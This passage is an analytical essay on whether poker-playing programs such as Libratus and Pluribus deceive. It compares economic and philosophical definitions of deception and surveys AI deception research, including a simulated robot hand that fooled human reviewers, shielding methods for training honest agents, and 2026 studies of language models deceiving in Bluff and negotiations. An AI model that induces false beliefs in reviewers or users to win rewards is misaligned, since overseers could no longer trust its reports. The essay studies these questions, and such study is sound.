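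But the range describes what an ideal observer would believe, and a real opponent may believe something different. Suppose the opponent in the Kuhn example believes that every bet means a king. The program's range after a bet still gives the jack a probability of 1/4, because the range depends only on the rules and the program's own strategy. A fuller model would assign a probability to each of several beliefs the opponent might have. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes such a model as a distribution over distributions, which can include further levels of beliefs about beliefs.

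A model of other people can be idealised and still be a model, as when people predict others by assuming they are rational, sometimes wrongly. Given the objection, then, it is too strong to say that these programs represent nothing about belief. During search, they use the beliefs that a perfectly informed and rational observer would have about their hands. But they don't estimate what the person at the table actually believes, and they don't have the goal of making that belief false. They would bluff equally often against a trusting opponent and a suspicious one who had made the same bets.

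## Whether an equilibrium bluff causes a false belief

In equilibrium, a player knows how often his opponent bluffs, so he correctly judges how likely her bet is to be a bluff, even when he folds a better hand to one. Economists disagree about whether such a bluff deceives him.

### The opponent's beliefs in the one-bet game

Suppose the opponent in the one-bet game knows the bettor's equilibrium strategy, which is to bet every strong hand and half of the weak ones. Before she acts, he believes the probability that her hand is weak is 1/2. If she bets, he lowers that probability to 1/3, because two thirds of her bets are with strong hands. If she checks, he knows her hand is weak.

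| Her hand and action | How often this happens | Probability he then gives to her real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, bets | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Weak, bets | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Weak, checks | 1/4 | 1 |

The opponent's estimate of a 1/3 chance that the bettor has a weak hand is right on average, since about 100 of every 300 bets will be bluffs. But in each of those 100 hands, the bet has lowered his estimate from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the hand is weak.

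Averaged over all hands, watching her raises the probability he gives to her real hand from 1/2 to 2/3. If she never bluffed, it would rise to 1, and if she bluffed with every weak hand, it would stay at 1/2. Her bluffs therefore hide some, but not all, of what her bets would otherwise reveal.

This average rewards overconfidence. An opponent who took every bet as proof of a strong hand would average 3/4, more than one who reasons correctly. Squaring the gap between his probability and the truth avoids this problem. The average squared error is 1/4 for an opponent who ignores her actions, 1/6 for one who reasons correctly, and 1/4 for one who trusts every bet, so by this measure watching her helps him only if he allows for bluffs.

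### The view that equilibrium excludes false belief

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, define deception as using communication to create false beliefs and then exploiting them. They argue that such beliefs cannot exist in an ordinary equilibrium, where players know each other's strategies and reason correctly from them. They contrast deception with bluffing in poker, where the bluffer exploits a belief that is "imprecise—but not incorrect".

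This describes the opponent in the one-bet game well. He cannot tell a bluff from a value bet, but nobody with the same information could improve on his estimate of 1/3.

Kartik and colleagues do find deception when some people are credulous. In one application of their model, a financial analyst knows what a stock is worth and wants investors to value it more highly. Sophisticated investors know how much he exaggerates and work out the true value, while credulous ones believe what he says. Suppose a quarter of the investors are credulous and he wants the average estimate to be 1 point too high. In equilibrium he overstates the value by 4 points, which deceives the credulous investors into estimating it 4 points too high, while the sophisticated ones estimate it correctly.

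A poker player who thinks every bet means a strong hand has a false belief whenever the bettor bluffs. But in the one-bet game, a bettor who keeps to her equilibrium strategy gets the same average result however he responds, so she gains nothing from his mistake. She would have to bluff more often to profit from it. Her equilibrium bluffs cause a false belief but don't exploit it, so they meet only half of the definition.

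Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, explains why equilibrium leaves so little room for deception. Equilibrium assumes that players choose the best action given their beliefs, and that their beliefs about each other's strategies are correct. The second assumption is much stronger. Crawford notes that people often deceive each other even in zero-sum games. In 1944, for example, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans put too many defences at Calais while the real invasion landed in Normandy. Kartik and colleagues' argument therefore applies to opponents who know the strategy they face, and real opponents may not know it.

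A poker bet also differs from a fake army because a bluffer can lose chips. When two players have opposed interests and the sender loses almost nothing by sending a message, the receiver ignores the message in equilibrium. A player who bets a weak hand loses a chip if her opponent calls, so she bets weak hands less often than strong ones. Her opponent therefore has a reason to take her bet seriously, and a bluff can move his belief in the wrong direction.

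### Sobel's comparison with other available actions

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), the economist Joel Sobel argues that deception is compatible with equilibrium. In his model, a sender knows a hidden fact, called the state, and a receiver sees the sender's message before making a decision. In poker, the state is the bettor's hand and the message is her bet or check. To identify deception, Sobel compares the belief that a message causes with the beliefs that other available messages would have caused.

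A message m is deceptive in a given state if the sender could have sent another message n such that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth).

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and the belief after n must give the truth a nonzero probability. With only two possible states, n would therefore have led the receiver to give the truth a higher probability.

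In the one-bet game, checking with a weak hand would have shown the opponent that it was weak. After a bet, he gives a weak hand a probability of only 1/3, which fits the formula with p = 1/3. The bluff is therefore deceptive, even though the opponent has reasoned perfectly. Sobel gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which the sender always uses one message in one state and mixes two messages in the other.

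A simpler definition would compare the receiver's belief after the message with his belief before it. The bluff in the one-bet game is also deceptive under this definition, because the receiver's probability for the true hand falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This definition and Sobel's can disagree when there are more than two actions. Suppose a player can check, bet small or bet large. His opponent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that he has a weak hand, and revises this to 90% after a check, 60% after a small bet and 30% after a large one. If the hand is weak, a small bet moves the opponent towards the truth, but it is deceptive under Sobel's definition because a check would have moved him further.

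Sobel gives two reasons for not using the earlier belief as the benchmark. A receiver might hold a worse belief after every message, for reasons unrelated to the sender, and the sender would then count as deceptive without having influenced him. In some situations, the sender might also be unable to avoid deceiving. Under Sobel's definition, nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages, and a sender always has at least one non-deceptive option.

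The definition is very broad, however. If the rules let the bettor show her cards, an ordinary bet with a strong hand would also be deceptive, because it leaves the opponent believing with probability 2/3 that her hand is strong when she could have made him certain. Sobel accepts this consequence in games of disclosure, where a sender who could reveal the whole truth is deceptive if she reveals only part of it. People would usually call this keeping a secret. The bluff in the one-bet game differs from ordinary secrecy because it makes the opponent's belief less accurate than it was before the bet.

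### Charades and bluffs

Sobel calls an action a "charade" when the sender would earn more from another action if the receiver knew the state in responding to either. A bluff is an action that is both a charade and deceptive.

If the opponent knew that the bettor's hand was weak, he would call a bet, and she would lose 1 chip by betting and nothing by checking. Betting a weak hand is therefore a charade. If he knew that her hand was strong, he would fold to a bet, and she would win the 1-chip pot whether she bet or checked, so neither action is a charade.

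| Her hand and action | His probability for the real hand | His probability if she had done the opposite | Deceptive | Charade | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, bets | 2/3 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Weak, bets | 1/3 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak, checks | 1 | 1/3 | No | No | No |
| Strong, checks (never in equilibrium) | 0 | 2/3 | Yes | No | No |

In this game, Sobel's bluffs are the ones poker players would recognise. He calls poker "perhaps the canonical example" of a game with bluffing. He also argues that an informed player who uses a mixed strategy in a zero-sum game is nearly always bluffing, and that such equilibria are "typically deceptive".

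A player can bluff without lying. Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false, and a bet has no accepted meaning of this kind. It suggests a strong hand only because of how people play. A lie can also fail to deceive, as when sellers exaggerate and buyers correctly allow for it.

### When a bluff tells the opponent the truth

The one-bet game has only one kind of opponent, but in Kuhn poker the opponent also has a private card, and the same bluff can have opposite effects depending on that card. Suppose the first player again bets with a quarter of the jacks and three quarters of the kings. The table shows the probability the opponent assigns to the first player holding the jack.

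| Opponent's card | Before the first player acts | After a bet | After a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| King | 1/2 | 1 | 3/7 |

By Sobel's definition, when the first player bets with the jack, the bet deceives an opponent who has the queen but gives accurate information to one who has the king. The first player does not know which card the opponent has.

Von Neumann's model raises another difficulty. Its first player always bets a hand of 0.05, but Sobel writes that bluffs do not arise when a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, which would mean that this player is not bluffing. If the state is the hand's exact number, this follows from the definition, because a check would have ruled out 0.05, so betting leaves the opponent with a more accurate belief than checking would.

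The result changes if the state is which player has the better hand. For a pot-sized bet, an opponent with a hand of 5/9 initially gives himself a 5/9 chance of being ahead. A bet lowers this to 1/3, whereas a check would have raised it to 2/3. The bet with a hand of 0.05 is then deceptive. This description suits poker better, because an opponent deciding whether to call needs to know only whether he is ahead.

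### A bet also changes the stakes

Poker departs from Sobel's basic model, which assumes that the message does not directly affect the receiver's payoff. A bet does affect it, because the opponent must now risk a chip or give up the pot.

His definition of deception still applies, since it refers only to beliefs. But he also connects deception with damage, which occurs when a different message would have given the receiver a better result. In his model, a deceptive message is damaging if there are two states and the message changes the receiver's best decision. The table shows why this need not hold in the one-bet game, where the opponent calls half of all bets.

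| Bettor's hand | Opponent's average result if she checks | Opponent's average result if she bets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | −0.5 |
| Weak | 1 | 1 |

When she bluffs, he wins nothing if he folds and 2 chips if he calls, for an average of 1 chip. He would also have won 1 chip if she had checked, so the deceptive bet costs him nothing on average. Her value bet costs him an average of half a chip, because he sometimes calls it with a losing hand. Her bluffs hurt him only indirectly, by giving him a reason to call her value bets.

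### Deception as misleading an opponent who learns

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, take the opposite view to Sobel. They define non-deceptive play as following a fixed mixed strategy that is public knowledge. They note that earlier researchers modelled bluffing in Kuhn poker as deception through randomness, but they regard randomness as mere unpredictability. On this view, a player deceives nobody if she announces that she will toss a coin to decide whether to bet a weak hand and then does so.

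In their account, deception takes time because a player must first behave in a certain way to create an expectation, then profit by departing from it. Their example is a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. To study this, they assume that the opponent predicts a player's next action from how often the player has chosen each action before. The opponent then picks the action that would have earned the most against those past actions.

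One measure of the gain from deception is the deception bonus, which is the difference between two totals. The first is the most a player can earn against this opponent with any sequence of actions. The second is the most the player can earn by announcing a mixed strategy and keeping to it while the opponent responds as well as possible.

In one of their games, the first player chooses A or B in each round, and the second player guesses A, guesses B or sits out. The second player takes a point from the first for a correct guess and gives the first a point for a wrong one. Sitting out gives the second player a tiny reward and the first player nothing.

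If the first player announces a mixed strategy, their best choice is to play A and B each half the time. Guessing is then worth nothing on average, so the second player sits out and the first player earns 0. Suppose instead that the first player alternates between B and A against an opponent who learns from past frequencies.

| Round | First player | Second player | First player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
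| 1 | B | Guesses A | 1 |
| 2 | A | Guesses B | 1 |
| 3 | B | Sits out | 0 |
| 4 | A | Guesses B | 1 |
| 5 | B | Sits out | 0 |
| 6 | A | Guesses B | 1 |

In round 1 there is no record, so all three options look equally good and the second player guesses A by default. Before round 4, the first player has chosen B twice and A once, so the second player expects B, but the first player is certain to choose A. After an even number of rounds, the record is balanced and the tiny reward makes sitting out look best. Over 100 rounds, the first player earns 51 points, and the deception bonus is also 51. Nearly all of the bonus comes from a false expectation, but the first point comes only from the default guess.

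The one-bet game also has a deception bonus. Suppose the opponent sees the bettor's hand after every round and calls only when calling would have paid better than folding so far. She can predict what he will do, so she bets every weak hand when he will fold and none when he will call. Either way, she averages 1 chip a hand. The best she can do with an announced strategy is 0.75, so her bonus is 0.25 chips a hand. In a real game, he would learn less from the record because he would not see her cards after folding.

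Some games have no bonus. If one action is always best for the second player, as in another of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples, changing that player's expectations gains nothing. Even where there is a bonus, the best sequence can be hard to find. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that approximating the best result against this kind of learner is NP-hard even in zero-sum games, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

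The definition matches the difference between equilibrium and exploitative bluffing quite closely, because an equilibrium bluffer does not need to create an expectation and then break it. But a fixed strategy counts as non-deceptive only if it is also public, and the opponents did not know how often the programs bluffed.

### Deception through coarse reasoning

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions that lead others to draw wrong conclusions, in order to take advantage of them. They agree with Kartik and colleagues that nobody can deceive a player who fully understands the opponent's strategy. In their model, the deceived player correctly knows the opponent's strategy only as an average over several situations. They call this coarse reasoning, and in *A Theory of Deception* (2010) they apply it to bargaining.

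Their main example is a zero-sum game that two players play twice. The first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. The table shows how much the first player wins from the second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

In ordinary equilibrium play, the first player wins about 7.8 points over the two rounds. Now suppose the first player is equally likely to be a simple type, who chooses Up in both rounds, or a clever type, who chooses Up and then Down. The second player knows how often each type chooses Up overall (always for the simple type, half the time for the clever one) but does not distinguish between the first round and the second.

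Both types choose Up in the first round, so that choice is no evidence of which type the first player is. But the second player thinks the simple type is twice as likely as the clever type to choose Up, and so raises the probability of the simple type from 1/2 to 2/3. The second player therefore thinks Up is very likely in the second round and chooses Right. The clever type chooses Down and wins 7 points, for a total of 12.

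The clever type gives up half a point for this deception by playing Up in the first round, since a third option in the full game would win 5.5 points. The second player loses 10 points on average, about 2.2 more than necessary.

The same thing can happen in poker. Suppose a bettor plays nine small pots for every large one, which is 20 times as big. Every bet is the size of the pot. She never bluffs in small pots and bluffs with every weak hand in large ones. Her opponent knows only that she bets one weak hand in ten overall, so he thinks that 1 in 11 of her bets is a bluff. His estimate is correct across all her bets, and it leads him to fold every time, but half of her bets in large pots are bluffs. If a small pot is 1 chip, she wins an average of 24.5 chips over ten pots, compared with 21.75 if she played the equilibrium strategy in each.

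People do seem to reason this way in experiments. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had senders communicate repeatedly with receivers, with one key period that mattered more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders with a reason to mislead told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic earned more on average than the other strategies observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the key period. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the participants reason coarsely. These participants were not necessarily experts at the game, so professional poker players might do better.

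### Professionals who did not know the strategy

The professionals who played Libratus and Pluribus had to rely on the match and their experience with other players to estimate how often the programs bluffed. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments rarely have enough evidence to correct every mistake, so they rely on averages that combine different situations. The most common situations then have the most influence on what they expect in rare ones. No-limit hold'em has so many situations that even a professional must generalise in this way.

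Suppose a professional has mostly seen people make very large bets with strong hands, and thinks that only 10% of such bets are bluffs. If the program bluffs at the one-bet game's rate for a pot-sized bet, the true figure is 33%. When the program bluffs, his estimate of the chance that it has a weak hand falls from 50% to 10%. About 17 points of this drop would have occurred even if he had known the program's strategy, and the other 23 occur because he underestimates how often it bluffs.

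His belief is now false even by Kartik and colleagues' standard, and the bluff helped to cause it. But he had the mistaken estimate of 10% before he played, and the program did nothing to encourage it. Pluribus's strategy was fixed, so it never bet honestly for a while to make him trust its bets. That makes its bluffs very different from the deception Ettinger and Jehiel describe. Under Sobel's definition, the bluff would be deceptive whether or not the professional knew the strategy, provided he would have thought a weak hand more likely after a check than after the bet.

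A professional could also make the opposite mistake. If he thought half of the bets were bluffs, a bluff would leave his belief unchanged at 50%, but he would underestimate how often the program had a strong hand and call its value bets too often. Ettinger and Jehiel mention the common view that the biggest gains in poker come from having a strong hand when others think you are bluffing.

An opponent can also form false beliefs by averaging over different bet sizes. In the one-bet game, 25% of half-pot bets and 40% of double-pot bets should be bluffs. An opponent who saw both sizes equally often and combined them would estimate that 32.5% of the bets at each size were bluffs. He would then call every half-pot bet and fold to every double-pot bet.

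In the one-bet game, none of these mistakes loses money against an equilibrium bettor, because calling and folding earn the same on average. In full hold'em, mistakes can lose money even against a player who doesn't try to exploit them. Some of Libratus's winnings may have come from professionals who misjudged how often it bluffed, but nobody can check this without the hand records.

Ahmadi and colleagues note that an opponent who learns from past frequencies will eventually respond correctly to a fixed strategy, even if nobody announces it. Over a long enough match, then, keeping the strategy secret would make little difference. Professionals played 10,000 hands against a single copy of Pluribus, far too few to learn its frequencies in every situation. The players' comments do not show whether their estimates were wrong. Elias said he could not find a pattern in Pluribus's bets, which suggests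 that he was uncertain about what they meant rather than confident in a false belief.

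## Whether a program without human intentions can deceive

A professional who underestimates how often a program bluffs may form a false belief because of one of its bets. Many philosophers would not call this deception unless the bettor intended to cause that belief. Since it is unclear whether a poker program can intend anything, some researchers have proposed definitions of deception that leave out intention or define it by patterns of behaviour.

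### The intention requirement

James Mahon gives the traditional definition of deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike a lie, deception has to succeed, so a trick that fools nobody is only attempted deception.

Someone can deceive without making a statement. Kant's example was packing a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief. A bet could therefore deceive someone, even though it is not a claim about the bettor's cards.

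The Oxford English Dictionary has a simpler definition of "deceive", "to cause to believe what is false", which does not mention intention. One objection is that this definition is too broad. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive everyone who saw it, and an innocent misunderstanding would count as deception. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Philosophers who require intention, such as Thomas Carson, would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him.

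Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that deception can be unintentional. One argument for this view is that Paul has the same false belief whatever Steffi meant. Her intention matters a great deal if "deception" describes something she did wrong, but hardly at all if it describes what happened to Paul.

Chisholm and Feehan also count preventing someone from gaining a true belief as deception. On that view, poker players who keep their cards face down could be deceiving the whole table. Critics reply that ignorance is different from error, since someone can not know the capital of Estonia without believing it is Riga. A definition can drop the intention requirement without counting keeping someone ignorant as deception.

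Carson relaxes a different part of the traditional definition. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Carson counts this as deception because his definition requires only that Michael not believe the bridge is safe, not that he believe it is dangerous. A program with no beliefs would meet this condition, but to deceive, it would still have to cause the false belief intentionally.

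### Noam Brown's view

Brown told the BBC that bluffing "is actually mathematical behaviour", though people think of it as a very human trait. He said that when the program bluffs, "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", and that bluffing is just the way to make the most money. ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I'm neither shaken nor stirred* quotes these remarks. Popular Science also reported, in its reporter's words rather than Brown's, that the program does not see bluffing as a lie.

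The mathematics of the one-bet game and the way self-play arrives at bluffs both support Brown's first point. But a bluff can be mathematical and still be deceptive, just as a swindler's lie is still deceptive if he calculated that it would make the most money.

His second point, that Pluribus doesn't view bluffing as dishonest, is true but doesn't settle whether its bluffs are deceptive. Pluribus has no concept of dishonesty, so it doesn't view bluffing as honest either. People can also deceive without thinking of it as deception. For example, a salesman who regards exaggeration as normal business may still intend his customers to believe something false.

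The traditional definition of deception requires the aim of causing a false belief. Pluribus seems to lack this aim, since its training and search refer only to chips. By this definition, then, Brown is right that its bluffs are not deceptive, but the reason is the missing aim rather than the program's view of bluffing.

Popular Science described bluffing as a strategy to get the opponent to fold. A bluff that cannot win a showdown makes money only if the opponent folds, so it is more natural to describe the program as aiming to make the opponent fold than as aiming to create a false belief. These aims differ because an opponent can fold without believing anything false.

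### Deception as a pattern of false beliefs

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. A system meets this definition if it regularly causes false beliefs because doing so helps it win a game or please a user, but not if it just makes random mistakes.

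Park and colleagues leave intention out of their definition of deception because it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires. They mainly want to reduce risk, and they argue that for this purpose it is enough to ask whether a system's behaviour follows patterns that people would call deceptive in a human. Widespread false beliefs could do harm even if philosophers never agreed on what had caused them.

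Under Park and colleagues' definition, a system can deceive even when it is hard to find an intention to deceive. In one of their examples, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved of the result. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The system was not explicitly aware of the reviewers, but they falsely believed it had grasped the ball, and their approval reinforced the behaviour.

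Park and colleagues also argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on the role it plays in a system and not on what the system is made of. In one version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Other versions also require internal representations of a particular kind, and Park and colleagues leave open whether AI systems have them.

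On the first version, Libratus plausibly wants chips, but that does not mean it wants its opponents to believe something false, since it would bluff just as often against a machine that folded at random half the time.

A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), similarly defines deception as a system inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit it. The survey bases this definition on signalling theory from the study of animal deception.

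Definitions of this kind cover systems that work in very different ways. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* contrasts systems that learn deceptive behaviour by trial and error with systems that model another agent's inferences and try to distort them. Poker programs fall between these because they calculate an observer's inferences during search but do not try to distort them.

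### Pluribus as an example of deception

Park and colleagues include Pluribus among their examples, citing a video of its game against five professionals. Pluribus did not have the best cards, but it made a large bet that would usually indicate a strong hand, and the other players folded. Park and colleagues call this strategic misrepresentation and say it helped Pluribus become the first AI system to reach superhuman performance in heads-up no-limit hold'em.

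This confuses Pluribus with Libratus, which achieved the heads-up result, as Fortune (2019) reported. The mistake remains in the website Brewminate's reprint of the revised version that Park and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. The difference matters here because CFR's equilibrium guarantee covers Libratus's heads-up game but not Pluribus's game.

Parts of the definition clearly fit Pluribus, which bluffs regularly and was trained to win chips rather than to tell the truth. But the video does not show that anyone formed a false belief. In the one-bet game, an opponent who correctly thinks that one bet in three is a bluff still folds half the time, so a fold alone does not prove that the player believed something false.

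An equilibrium bluff also probably doesn't use false beliefs as a means to anything. In the one-bet game, the bettor gains from calls to her value bets, which her opponent makes because he correctly believes that she sometimes bluffs. The definition fits an exploitative bluff better, at least when the opponent folds too often because he underestimates how much she bluffs.

In the published version, Park and colleagues acknowledge that the word "systematic" is subjective and say they use the definition more as a guide than as a standard they can apply consistently.

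In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert said that the paper by Park and colleagues overlooked the people who set an AI system's goals. The expert considered these people part of the system and argued that moral agency is distributed among those who make and use it. The expert also asked which was more deceptive, a system trained to excel at a game like Texas hold'em or a company that tried to persuade the public that such a system would not lie to win. Park and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly.

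The criticism concerns responsibility more than the definition, but it suggests looking for the missing intention in the developers. People can deceive through a machine, for instance by entering false answers at a cash machine to lie to a bank. Brown and Sandholm's role was less direct. They intended to build a winning program and knew it would bluff, but they did not choose its bets in particular hands or aim to give the professionals any particular false belief.

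### Belief and intention as patterns of choice

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) keeps belief and intention in its definition of deception but describes both in terms of behaviour. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another. It takes the following definitions from earlier work.

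- **Belief:** An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.
- **Intention:** An agent intends an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. To test this, suppose the outcome would happen anyway. If the agent would then be willing to switch to the alternative, it intended the outcome.
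- **Deception:** One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the first agent does not believe it.

Under the definition, the deceiver has to intend the other agent's decision but does not have to intend the false belief. A program that aims only to make its opponent fold could therefore meet the definition.

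Sahbane and colleagues give the example of a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 points if the target does not attack. It also earns 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

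In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

| Signaller's type | Payoff for defending | Payoff for retreating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

Strong and weak signallers both do better by defending. The target should leave a defending signaller alone, because it is strong nine times in ten. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions for deception hold.

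1. The signaller intends to prevent an attack. Its equilibrium policy earns 2.9 points on average, while the honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8. If the target were never going to attack, the honest policy would earn 3 points and the signaller would prefer it.
2. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It does not attack, just as if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness.
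3. The signaller does not believe that it is strong. It would defend whatever it observed, so its behaviour fails the test for that belief. (Sahbane and colleagues write "weak" instead of "strong" when they check this condition, apparently by mistake.)

The target also estimates the odds accurately. It gives the signaller a 90% chance of being strong before the signaller acts, and this estimate doesn't change afterwards, because strong and weak signallers both defend. Kartik and colleagues would therefore not call its belief false. Under the behavioural definition, however, the 90% estimate counts as a belief that the signaller is strong, because the target can only attack or not attack.

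### The three conditions in the one-bet game

One version of the one-bet game works much like the war game. If the bettor has a strong hand nine times in ten, she can bet every hand, and her opponent should always fold. When her hand is weak, he folds just as he would if he had seen a strong hand, but he would have called if he had seen her real one. She would be willing to check if he were going to give up the pot anyway, so she intends his fold. By this definition she deceives him, and so would a program that had learned the same strategy through CFR.

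The definition is harder to apply to the usual version, in which strong and weak hands are equally likely and the opponent calls half of her bets. Suppose he decides by tossing a coin, folding on heads and calling on tails. Sahbane and colleagues' framework treats all chance events as fixed at the start of the game, so the result of each toss is already set and determines whether he folds or calls. The table shows six typical bets.

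| Her hand | His coin | His action | What he "believes" | True or false | Number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Heads | Folds | She is strong | True | 2 |
| Strong | Tails | Calls | She is weak | False | 2 |
| Weak | Heads | Folds | She is strong | False | 1 |
| Weak | Tails | Calls | She is weak | True | 1 |

In all six cases, he has the same information and thinks there is a one in three chance that she is bluffing. But his "belief" changes with the coin. Her bluff can deceive him only if the coin lands heads, although the coin has nothing to do with her cards. He also forms a false "belief" whenever he calls a value bet.

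One could instead treat tossing the coin as a single way of acting. It differs both from what he would do if he had seen that her hand was strong (always fold) and from what he would do if he had seen that it was weak (always call). He would then have no belief about her hand, so she could never deceive him, whereas under the other treatment half of her bluffs leave him with a false belief.

The test for intention also works poorly for an equilibrium bluff. In the war game, the target can attack no matter what the signaller does, but in the one-bet game, the opponent has a decision to make only if she bets. Applying the test means imagining that he would give up the pot even if she checked. She would then be willing to check her weak hands, but she already is, because bluffing earns no more than checking when he calls half her bets. She therefore has no preference for bluffing that his folds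 could explain.

An exploitative bluff passes the test more clearly. Against an opponent who folds too often, a player prefers to bluff because it may make him fold. She would be willing to check if he were going to give up the pot anyway.

A poker program also raises the question of which system has the intention. Sahbane and colleagues count something as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A stored blueprint would not change if the rules of poker changed, but the training process that produced it would find a different strategy, and Pluribus's search could also respond to new payoffs. Any intention in this sense may therefore belong to the process that computes the strategy rather than to the finished table of probabilities.

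### Training without deception

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to prevent an agent from learning to deceive. One, called path-specific objectives, removes the agent's influence on the other player's decision during training. In the war game, the signaller then gains nothing by appearing strong, so it learns to retreat when weak.

The second method, shielding, starts with a reference policy known to be honest. When training finds a policy that earns more, an algorithm checks it for deception in every possible situation. If the new policy passes, it becomes the reference policy.

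The researchers used a second game, in which the signaller sees a random number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to the target, which then bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller usually earns points only when the target is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by getting the target to bet on a particular wrong number. Even if the signaller misreports the number on those occasions, the target does best to trust every report, since nine in ten are true.

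| Method | War game | Reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| No prevention | Highest-earning policy, deceptive | Highest-earning policy, deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Path-specific objectives failed in the reporting game because the signaller can earn points only by influencing the target. Removing that influence also removes the signaller's incentive to report the truth.

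Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and the games are very small. Each game has a single round, and the target's policy never changes. Checking every situation might be impossible in a larger game. Shielding also requires an honest policy to start from.

The fixed target would matter especially in poker. Suppose a shield stopped the bettor in the one-bet game from ever bluffing. If she trained against an opponent who kept calling half her bets, she would seem to lose nothing by being honest, but a real opponent would eventually notice and stop calling.

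### Language models that write down their reasoning

Researchers studying Libratus and Pluribus have only numbers to examine, but language models can write out their reasoning before they act. Two studies from 2026 look for intention or commitment in this text.

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play no-limit hold'em against each other in 50 tournaments of 20 hands. They scored each model on nine skills, including bluffing. To score bluffing, they had another language model read a player's reasoning whenever that player bet or raised with a low chance of winning, and judge whether the player had done so intentionally. The judge was from a different model family than any of the players, because models tend to favour text from their own family.

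Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, 0.83 out of 1. It was also the most aggressive player, with more than three bets or raises for every call, and finished second in chips behind Claude Opus 4.6. The bluffing score depends partly on intention, but also on whether the bluff suited the situation and whether it succeeded.

"Intentional" here means "not accidental." A language model can bet a weak hand because it misread its cards as strong, and the judge is meant to separate such mistakes from real bluffs. But a player can bet a weak hand on purpose without intending to cause a false belief. If it wrote only that the others would probably fold, the judge could still label the bet intentional.

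In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the moment when a model's reasoning commits it to deception. Nobody instructed the models to deceive. The five settings included selling a used car, negotiating a job offer, and the card game Bluff, in which a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. The researchers counted an announcement as deceptive if it did not match the cards. This is easier to check than a poker bluff, because the announcement makes a definite claim that can be false.

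The researchers stopped each piece of reasoning after a chosen sentence, had the model complete it 50 times from there, and counted the deceptive completions. They did this at different stopping points, and if adding one sentence raised the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points, they treated that sentence as a point of commitment. The table combines all five settings.

| Model | Deceptive responses with a point of commitment | Average position of the first one in the reasoning |
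|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% |

For three of the four models, most deceptive responses had no such point. In those responses, the probability of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start. The figures do not measure how often the models deceive, because Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which a model sometimes answered honestly and sometimes deceptively.

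Human readers also judged 100 examples that all ended in deception. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the text stopped just before the sentence that marked the point of commitment, and in 78.7% when the text included that sentence. Readers can therefore often recognise the change in the text.

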